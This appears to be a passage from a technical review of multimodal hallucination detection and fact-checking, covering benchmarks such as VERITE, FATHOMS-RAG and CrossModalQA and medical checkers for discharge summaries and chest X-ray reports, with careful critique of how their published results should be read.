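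The 3.1-point gain on MOCHEG is evidence that images can help check text claims. But the versions with and without images may have used different text, because a model that can't see an image may search again. The written summaries may also have described some of the images, which would make the measured benefit too small. And because there was no control with unrelated images, some of the gain could come from the presence of images rather than their content.

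The other rows are harder to interpret because DEFAME's tools don't separate text from images. An image search returns web pages whose text DEFAME also reads, and a web search also downloads the images on the pages it finds. Reverse image search mattered most on VERITE, where removing it lowered the score by 10.2 points, but much of its value may come from the text around each copy of a picture.

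On MOCHEG, web search was by far DEFAME's most important tool. Without it, DEFAME did worse than GPT-4o did with no tools. MOCHEG's claims are older, so GPT-4o may have memorized many of them in training, whereas DEFAME may withhold a verdict when its remaining tools return nothing useful.

Much of DEFAME's lead over earlier systems comes from GPT-4o. DEFAME's accuracy on MOCHEG is 10.6 points above the best earlier result, but GPT-4o without tools accounts for 5.1 of those points. On VERITE, GPT-4o accounts for 20.7 of the 25.9 points. By contrast, the full system scored 34.5 points higher than GPT-4o alone on ClaimReview2024+, where the claims were too recent for their fact-checks to be in GPT-4o's training data.

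### When one modality is enough

A detector can sometimes classify examples in a dataset of images and text without using both. If false captions tend to be more sensational than true ones, for example, it can find them from the text alone. Researchers call this unimodal bias. VERITE reports it in earlier benchmarks, where detectors that used only text or only images could beat detectors that used both.

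VERITE reduces the problem by using the same image or caption in both true and false pairs. The pattern looks like this for the fictional bridge:

| Photograph | Caption | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd at the bridge's opening | "The opening of the Aldermere Bridge" | True |
| Crowd at the bridge's opening | "A protest at the Aldermere Bridge" | False (miscaptioned) |
| Crowd at another event | "The opening of the Aldermere Bridge" | False (out of context) |

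A detector given only the photograph must label the first two pairs the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. A detector given only the caption has the same problem with the first and third pairs. Separate results for miscaptioned and out-of-context pairs are therefore more informative than a single accuracy figure.

AITR, an earlier detector, was 82.7% accurate at telling true image-caption pairs from out-of-context ones, better than DEFAME's 78.4%, but its accuracy fell to 51.8% on true and miscaptioned pairs, about the same as guessing. A detector can find many out-of-context pairs by measuring similarity, because a swapped photograph often matches the caption less well than the original did. But a false caption can match its photograph closely. Cao and colleagues cite research showing that detectors can score well on artificial datasets by measuring similarity, without checking any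 facts.

About two thirds of the pairs in VERITE are false, so always answering "false" would give a combined accuracy of 66%. The best earlier result in Braun and colleagues' comparison, which they calculated from other published figures, is 58.0%. DEFAME's large lead is therefore over a system that was less accurate than answering "false" every time.

Developers need to take the same care when they add images to textual evidence. They can run the judge with the article alone and then with the photograph alone to see how many claims can be decided from each source and how many need both.

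### Images that mislead the judge

A photograph can show the right kind of thing without being evidence for the claim. Braun and colleagues examined 119 of DEFAME's errors and found that it sometimes accepted a claim as soon as it retrieved an image that matched the text, even if the claim used a different image. In the bridge example, a detector might mistake a photograph of a different two-towered bridge for confirmation.

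Image tools can also contradict textual evidence. One claim in ClaimReview2024+ was that a photograph showed Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, after he was shot. DEFAME's location tool suggested that the picture came from Poland or the Czech Republic, but news reports placed the shooting in Slovakia. DEFAME relied on the reports and correctly accepted the claim. Giving every tool equal weight might have led to the wrong verdict.

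Neither example shows how often images mislead a judge. To measure this, researchers could take claims that a judge gets right with the article alone, add a misleading photograph and count how many verdicts change. For the claim about two towers, the photograph could show a similar bridge with one tower. None of the fact-checking experiments described here includes such a test.

### Answers hidden in tables and figures

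Many documents contain evidence that a text search misses. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into machine-readable text, can recover the labels on a bar chart but may not recover the heights of the bars. Gao and colleagues note that text-based systems also lose much of a document's layout and structure.

In *FATHOMS-RAG*, Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects answers, using 93 questions they wrote about eight research papers on artificial intelligence. The questions fall into five categories: text, tables, images, combinations of these in one paper, and combinations across several papers.

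They identified hallucinations in two steps. First, a program looked for the phrases that a correct answer had to contain:

correctness = required phrases found / required phrases

If a question had several acceptable answers, the program used the best match. A classifier then compared the answer with labelled examples to decide whether it was a statement or an abstention, such as "I cannot answer from the given context". Only statements with a correctness score below 1 counted as hallucinations.

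This rule is stricter than the usual definition in some ways and looser in others. If the correct answer is "red, green and blue", then "red and green" counts as a hallucination although it may contain nothing false. A correct answer in different words can also count as a hallucination. But an answer with all three colours and an invented fourth would pass. The rule needs the correct answer, so it can score a system on a test but can't check an answer when the correct one isn't known.

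One reviewer checked the hallucination labels on a sample of 48 results and mostly agreed with them, giving an average agreement score of 4.53 out of 5. Agreement was lowest for the text-only system, at 3.94. The classifier twice treated a phrase such as "the provided excerpt does not contain" as a factual statement, so the text-only system's hallucination rate may be somewhat too high.

That system searched the papers' text and gave the model three short passages, ignoring tables and images. A second system used OCR and tried to recover the structure of tables. Hildebrand and colleagues ran each with six open models, and also tested four closed models that can read images. The table gives average hallucination rates, with question counts inferred from the published percentages:

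| Where the answer is | Questions | Text only | With OCR | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 31 | 32% | 29% | 8% |
| Table | 13 | 54% | 42% | 12% |
| Image | 14 | 58% | 42% | 23% |
| Combination in one paper | 25 | 62% | 55% | 24% |
| Combination across papers | 10 | 65% | 58% | 50% |

The text-only system hallucinated much more often when the answer was in a table or an image. The closed models did better in every category, leading the text-only system by 24 points on text questions and 35 on image questions. Reading images gives no advantage on text questions, so perhaps 11 of the 35 points come from that ability and the rest from stronger models or better retrieval. This estimate is uncertain because there were 14 image questions, so each answer changes a model's rate by 7 points.

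The comparison with OCR has a similar problem. The OCR system was given the relevant papers and could pass the model up to 15,000 characters from each, while the text-only system had to find its own passages. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's correctness from 62% to 78% even on text questions, which don't depend on figures, so the extra text probably explains some of the improvement on other questions too. Correctness on table questions didn't improve on average and stayed below 16% with both systems.

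A model can abstain instead of hallucinating when evidence is missing. With the text-only system, Gemma 3 1B and gpt-oss-120b each answered 7% of image questions correctly. Gemma hallucinated on 86% of them and gpt-oss on 36%, because gpt-oss abstained on more than half. A developer who can't add images can still reduce hallucinations by choosing a model that abstains when it lacks the answer.

### Text questions with visual answers

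Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026) come closer to the fair test in *CrossModalQA*. They created 1,863 text-only questions that require evidence from Wikipedia articles and images. In one main experiment, they gave GPT-4o the correct articles, the correct images, both or neither. The model and questions stayed the same throughout, and adding the images did not change the articles.

The questions follow five patterns. An image-to-text question might describe a bridge's appearance and ask when it opened. A text-to-image question might give its opening date and location and ask what colour its towers are. The other three types require going from an image to text and then to another image, finding something that several pictured objects have in common, or comparing a set of images.

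The table gives the percentage of answers that contained everything in the reference answer and nothing else:

| Question pattern | No evidence | Articles | Images | Both | Gain from adding images to articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 20.2 | 75.7 | 30.9 | 77.3 | 1.6 |
| Text to image | 29.8 | 31.1 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 33.1 |
| Image to text to image | 37.2 | 39.4 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 30.7 |
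| Something in common | 21.7 | 81.1 | 43.5 | 82.9 | 1.8 |
| Set of images | 8.3 | 17.0 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 12.2 |
| All questions | 24.3 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 66.1 | 16.3 |

Images added about 30 points when the answer was something visible, but less than 2 points when the answer was in the articles. The average gain of 16.3 points therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Cai and colleagues chose subjects that people can recognise by sight, such as animals, buildings and paintings, and kept only questions that were checked to need both text and images. The gain on ordinary questions would probably be much smaller.

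Supplying the correct evidence also makes some questions easier than intended. For a question about the colour of a bridge's towers, the model should first use text to work out which bridge it is, but it can skip this step if it receives the right photograph. Cai and colleagues say this is why images alone did slightly better than images and articles together on two of the patterns. The same shortcut probably helps with image-to-text questions, because the right article already identifies the bridge that the model was supposed to recognise.

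Real searches were much less helpful. M²RAG, a system that retrieves articles and images, gave GPT-4o at least one relevant item in its first five results for 71% of questions, but on average it found only 32% of the items needed. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.3% when GPT-4o used only its memory to 14.2% when it used M²RAG's results.

Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to missing and distracting evidence. But F1, which gives partial credit, was almost the same, at 27.5% with M²RAG and 27.6% without it. So the retrieved material may have added unnecessary statements to GPT-4o's answers more than it reduced the correct information in them. These additions still matter for hallucination detection because each one is another claim to check.

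Cai and colleagues also conclude that better retrieval helps more than a stronger model. Giving GPT-4o the correct evidence raised its score by 41.8 points, whereas replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o raised the score by only 4.5. But both models date from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how a recent model would compare.

### Better answers and better detection

FATHOMS-RAG and CrossModalQA measure how well models answer questions. Images that improve answers prevent some hallucinations, but they don't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to detect.

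Suppose a text-only system makes 40 errors in 100 answers and a detector catches 30 of them. With images, the system makes 15 errors, but these are harder to recognise, and the detector catches 7. Its recall falls from 75% to 47%, although users see 8 undetected errors instead of 10. Whether the images helped depends on whether the developers care about the detector or the whole system.

To study detection separately, researchers need to keep the answers fixed and change only what the judge receives. None of the experiments described here does this with answers from language models:

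| Experiment | Same cases and model | Same text with and without images | Unrelated-image control | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVerImaTeC competition | Same cases, different models | No | No | Verdicts on human claims |
| DEFAME with images withheld | Yes | Not guaranteed | No | Verdicts on human claims |
| FATHOMS-RAG | Same questions, different systems | No | No | Answers |
| CrossModalQA with correct evidence | Yes | Yes | No | Answers |

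CrossModalQA could provide most of the material for such an experiment. Researchers could collect several models' answers from memory and label the claims in them using the reference answers. A judge without access to the reference answers would then check each claim three times, using the correct articles alone, the articles with the correct images, and the articles with images from another question. Results for each question pattern would show whether images help the judge only with visible details, and whether they cause new errors on claims that can be checked using the articles alone.

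## Use in medicine and in document tools

Hospitals usually already have the evidence needed to check a model's output. A discharge summary, the document a hospital writes when a patient leaves, can be checked against the patient's record, and an X-ray report can be checked against the stored scan. Researchers have built checkers for both kinds of text. Missed errors can harm patients, but false alarms also waste time because a person has to review every flagged claim.

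### When most claims are sound

Suppose a checker reads 10,000 claims a day, and 2% of them are hallucinated. It catches 80% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of the sound claims:

| | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Sound | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms flag actual hallucinations, so precision is 25%. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, reviewers spend about 16 hours a day on false alarms. On a test where half the claims are hallucinated, the same checker would have a precision of 94%.

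When errors are this rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 62%.

Rare errors also make a checker hard to test. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 20 hallucinations, so a measured recall of 80% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. Researchers can add errors to the sample, but the measured precision then depends on how many they add.

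### Checking a summary against the patient's record

Ye, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, check each sentence of a discharge summary against a knowledge graph built from that patient's record. The graph has nodes for diagnoses, medications, test results, procedures and so on. For each sentence, the system:

- finds the 20 nodes most similar to the sentence
- adds the nodes directly linked to them and summaries of the surrounding parts of the graph
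- has a language model compare the sentence with this evidence
- has the model decide whether the sentence is hallucinated, name the type of error and give an evidence grade

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Explicit support | The summary says pneumonia, and the record has a matching diagnosis code |
| E2 | Indirect support | The summary says diabetes, and the record shows only long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug |
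| E3 | No support | The summary mentions an appendectomy that appears nowhere in the record |
| E4 | Contradiction | The summary says aspirin 325 mg, and the record says 81 mg |

CuraView treats E3 and E4 as hallucinations. A program checks that the verdict matches the grade and that every E4 includes the conflicting record.

E3 resembles "not enough information", so counting it as a hallucination works only if the record is complete. In one case, CuraView flagged a correct sentence about intravenous fluids because the procedure records didn't list the treatment.

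Ye and colleagues trained and tested a detector using stored emergency-department records from one US hospital. A language model added plausible errors to summaries for 250 patients, and the labels came from its log of the changes. People who checked a sample by hand agreed with about 97% of the labels. The team trained the detector on 200 patients and tested it on 1,103 sentences from the other 50.

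The detector had an F1 of 0.831 on contradictions, compared with 0.639 for a baseline that searched the record as ordinary text. Ye and colleagues write that this comparison isolates the contribution of the graph, but the two systems also used different judges. The baseline used Qwen3-Plus, a large commercial model, while CuraView's result came from Qwen3-14B after training on planted errors. The results for E3 and E4 together allow a closer comparison:

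| Judge | Evidence | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Plus | Text search | 0.839 | 0.516 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-Plus | Graph | 0.833 | 0.544 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | Graph | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | Graph | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.823 |

With the same judge, the graph version scores only 0.019 higher, and some of that gain could come from chance or other differences between the two systems. Changing the judge to the untrained Qwen3-14B adds 0.119, about six times as much. In a separate ablation, better instructions for building the graph raised F1 from 0.553 to 0.791. For one patient, the original instructions had produced a graph in seven disconnected pieces. The ablation shows that a badly built graph hurts detection, but it did not test a version without a graph.

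Training raised F1 on contradictions by 50%, from 0.554 to 0.831, but this gain overstates how many more errors the detector finds. The untrained model already flagged 75% of all planted errors, but it correctly graded only 43% of the contradictions as E4. It apparently flagged many of the others as missing evidence.

CuraView's precision would also be much lower at a realistic error rate. In a study cited by Ye and colleagues, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47%. By default, CuraView's generator rewrites 40% of sentences. If 40% of the test sentences contain errors, the published scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 13%. On 10,000 sentences with a 1.47% hallucination rate, the detector would catch about 123 of 147 hallucinations and raise about 1,270 false alarms, for a precision of 9%.

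Ye and colleagues also ran the detector on real summaries that Meditron-7B, an open medical model, wrote for 25 patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%). No physician checked the results, and a false-alarm rate of 13% would produce about 20 flags even if every sentence were accurate. The detector classed 38 of the 45 as invented facts, the type it identified worst in the main test, with an F1 of 0.11. So neither the 29% rate nor the mix of error types is reliable evidence about Meditron-7B.

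### What an X-ray report can be checked against

Suppose a generated report reads, "The endotracheal tube ends 6 cm above the carina. A small right pneumothorax has grown since yesterday." An endotracheal tube is a breathing tube, the carina is the point where the windpipe divides, and a pneumothorax is air trapped around a lung. A checker can measure the tube's position on the scan and look for a right pneumothorax, but it needs yesterday's scan or report to check whether the pneumothorax has grown.

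None of the five radiology checkers below tests this last kind of claim against earlier scans or reports. RadFlag and ReXTrust look for signs of uncertainty or error in the model that wrote the report, while the other three examine the scan.

All five were tested on stored chest X-rays and model-generated reports, though one also used planted errors. The reference is usually a radiologist's report, not a new reading of the scan. If the radiologist left out a minor finding, a model's correct mention of it may be labeled a hallucination.

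### Checking the model that wrote the report

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) checks whole radiology reports by comparing repeated outputs. The report generator writes one report at a low temperature, which makes its output less varied, and several more at a higher temperature. GPT-4 then counts how many of the extra reports support each sentence in the first. For MedVersa, one of the two generators tested, RadFlag flags a sentence if fewer than six of the extra reports support it.

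The test covered 208 patient studies from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. GPT-4 also supplied the labels by comparing each sentence with the radiologist's report, and it agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences. RadFlag caught 28% of MedVersa's hallucinated sentences with a precision of 73%. It can also flag whole reports. The 57 it flagged averaged 4.2 hallucinations, compared with 1.9 in the other 151.

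RadFlag's high precision depends partly on how common hallucinations were. Zhang and colleagues put the rate for good report generators at about 40% of sentences, under a strict rule that counts a wrong severity, such as "mild" for "moderate", as a hallucination. At that rate, RadFlag's results imply that it flags about 7% of sentences without hallucinations. If 2% of sentences were hallucinated, its precision would be about 8%.

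ReXTrust (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) estimates the probability that each finding in a radiology report generated by the model MedVersa is hallucinated, using MedVersa's activations for that finding. The researchers trained it on reports for 231 patients and tested it on reports for 58 others. GPT-4o labelled the findings using the radiologists' reports.

| Detector | Evidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|
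| ReXTrust | MedVersa's activations | 0.875 |
| RadFlag | Repeated reports | 0.800 |
| Token entropy | MedVersa's token probabilities | 0.736 |
| UniHD, adapted to X-rays | The scan, through image tools | 0.657 |
| ReXTrust and RadFlag combined | Activations and repeated reports | 0.882 |

UniHD is the only detector in the table that examines the scan, and it did worse than token entropy. This doesn't show that scans are poor evidence, because UniHD was designed for everyday images, and Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptation may underestimate what it could do. ReXTrust also had the advantage of training on labelled MedVersa reports, so it could have learned which findings MedVersa often gets wrong, regardless of what a particular scan shows. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained only on the text of the findings, which would help to test this.

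Combining ReXTrust with RadFlag raised AUC by only 0.007. Both depend on the behaviour of the same generator, so this result doesn't show whether an independent reading of the scan would add more.

### Checking the scan

*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that takes a scan and a finding such as "edema". It predicts whether the finding is real and draws a box where it should be. For training, the researchers made more than 27 million false examples by reversing findings, moving them or replacing them with others.

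On planted errors, the checker was 90% to 94% accurate, but false findings greatly outnumber real ones in the data. If the test sets have the same mix as the full datasets, always answering "false" would also do well:

| Dataset | Always "false" | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome | 85% | 92% |
| MS-CXR | 92% | 94% |
| ChestX-ray8 | 87% | 92% |
| VinDr-CXR | 73% | 90% |

The checker also drew more accurate boxes than two earlier systems, although the average overlap with the correct box was only 0.49 to 0.57.

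Mahmood and colleagues then applied the checker to real reports from seven generators. They calculated one error score for each report from the checker's predictions and another from the reference annotations. The agreement between the two was 0.997, where 1 is perfect, which they take as a sign that the checker could replace the reference. However, calculating the agreement from the 28 published averages, one for each generator on each dataset, also gives 0.997. The result therefore shows that the checker estimates a generator's average error well. Because false alarms and missed errors can cancel out in an average, the result is little evidence that the checker finds the mistakes in one patient's report.

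*FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on measurements. When a report mentions an endotracheal tube, the system writes a short program that calls image tools to confirm the tube is there, locate its tip and the carina, and convert the distance between them from pixels to centimetres. It then corrects the report or removes the mention of the tube.

Across 11 report generators, the average error in the tube's position fell by 58%, from 1.93 cm to 0.82 cm. Heiman and colleagues describe this as a 135% improvement because they divide the change by the new error instead of the original one. Accuracy improved for ten generators, but RadFM's error rose from 0.65 cm to 1.04 cm. The tools have an average error of 0.94 cm on their own, so they can make a good measurement worse.

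The reference distances came from radiologists' reports, and a radiologist measured 45 more scans whose reports gave no distance. If a generated report gave no distance, the researchers scored it as 0 cm, so some of the improvement may come from filling gaps rather than correcting wrong figures. Radiologists also reviewed the system's 20 failures. In 60% of them, the system had identified the wrong tube, and in 35%, haze hid the carina. The system can't add a tube that is missing from the report. Running it on every scan instead found more of these tubes but also added many false ones.

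### Deleting findings that the scan doesn't support

*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) checks a wider range of claims. An image classifier looks for 13 findings, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs, and has a separate "No Finding" label. A language model writes code to compare the report with the classifier's results, and another rewrites the report. On average this takes 9 seconds and costs less than one cent per report.

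The test of CheXPoT used 4,145 stored scans. An automatic labeller extracted findings from both the generated reports and the radiologists' reports. For reports by MedGemma-4B, an open medical model, CheXPoT raised F1 across all labels from 0.230 to 0.494. However, "No Finding" accounts for 3,210 of the 5,852 reference labels. Deleting the last false finding from a report can therefore improve the score twice, by removing an error and by letting the labeller correctly mark the report as "No Finding".

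The second row below removes that label, using totals reconstructed from the published results for each finding:

| Labels | Precision before and after | Recall before and after | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19% → 47% | 28% → 52% | 0.23 → 0.49 |
| Without "No Finding" | 15% → 22% | 45% → 34% | 0.22 → 0.27 |

CheXPoT removed roughly 3,800 false findings and about 300 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the finding. For pneumothorax, false mentions fell from about 340 to 28, but correct mentions also fell, from 32 to 15 out of 101 cases. A large pneumothorax can be an emergency, so a doctor may prefer that the system put a warning beside the sentence rather than delete it.

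Guo and colleagues don't report how well the image classifier performs without the generated report, so it is unclear how much the report contributes to the result. They also don't combine the classifier with internal signals. None of these studies directly tests a second source by comparing ReXTrust, an X-ray classifier and both together on the same findings.

### A checker for answers about images

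Developers can add ready-made checkers to their own software. Strands Agents' *Multimodal faithfulness evaluator* is part of a toolkit for testing AI agents. The developer supplies an image, an instruction and the agent's answer, and a vision-language model judges the answer. The developer can choose the judge model, change its instructions or add a reference answer.

The evaluator returns 1.0 if the image supports everything in the answer and 0.0 if it finds any hallucination. Its definition of hallucination includes outside knowledge and unsupported guesses about emotions, brands or places. The documentation gives the example answer "A family is having a picnic in Central Park." If the photograph shows only a family on grass, the answer should score 0.0 even if the family really was in Central Park.

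For the fictional Aldermere Bridge, the answers "The bridge has two towers and opened in 1931" and "The bridge has five towers" would get the same score. The first is correct but includes a date that the photograph doesn't show, and the second is wrong. Strands Agents recommends adding a correctness evaluator to tell such answers apart. A developer could then keep the first answer and look for a source for the date.

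The toolkit also has a text-only version that checks an answer against the conversation history. Because the two evaluators use different sources, an answer could pass one and fail the other. LettuceDetect, the open detector for retrieved documents, returns a label for each token instead of a single score.

The documentation for the image evaluator gives no recall or false-alarm rate. A developer would have to measure both on labelled answers from their own application before estimating how many alarms reviewers would face.

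### Effects on reviewers and patients

None of the medical papers reports a measured effect on reviewers or patients. Ye and colleagues did not measure physicians' time or compare CuraView with physicians looking for the same errors. Guo and colleagues write that CheXPoT still needs a blind review by radiologists. In the FactCheXcker study, radiologists measured scans and examined failures, but they did not use the system while reporting on patients.

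Better detection scores may not lead to better reports. Reviewers may start to dismiss correct flags after many false alarms, and may read unflagged sentences less carefully. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning generated reports to reviewers with or without the checker's flags, then counting the errors left in the final reports, the correct findings removed and the minutes spent. A third group could see flags on randomly chosen sentences, to separate the checker's value from the effect of making people read more carefully.
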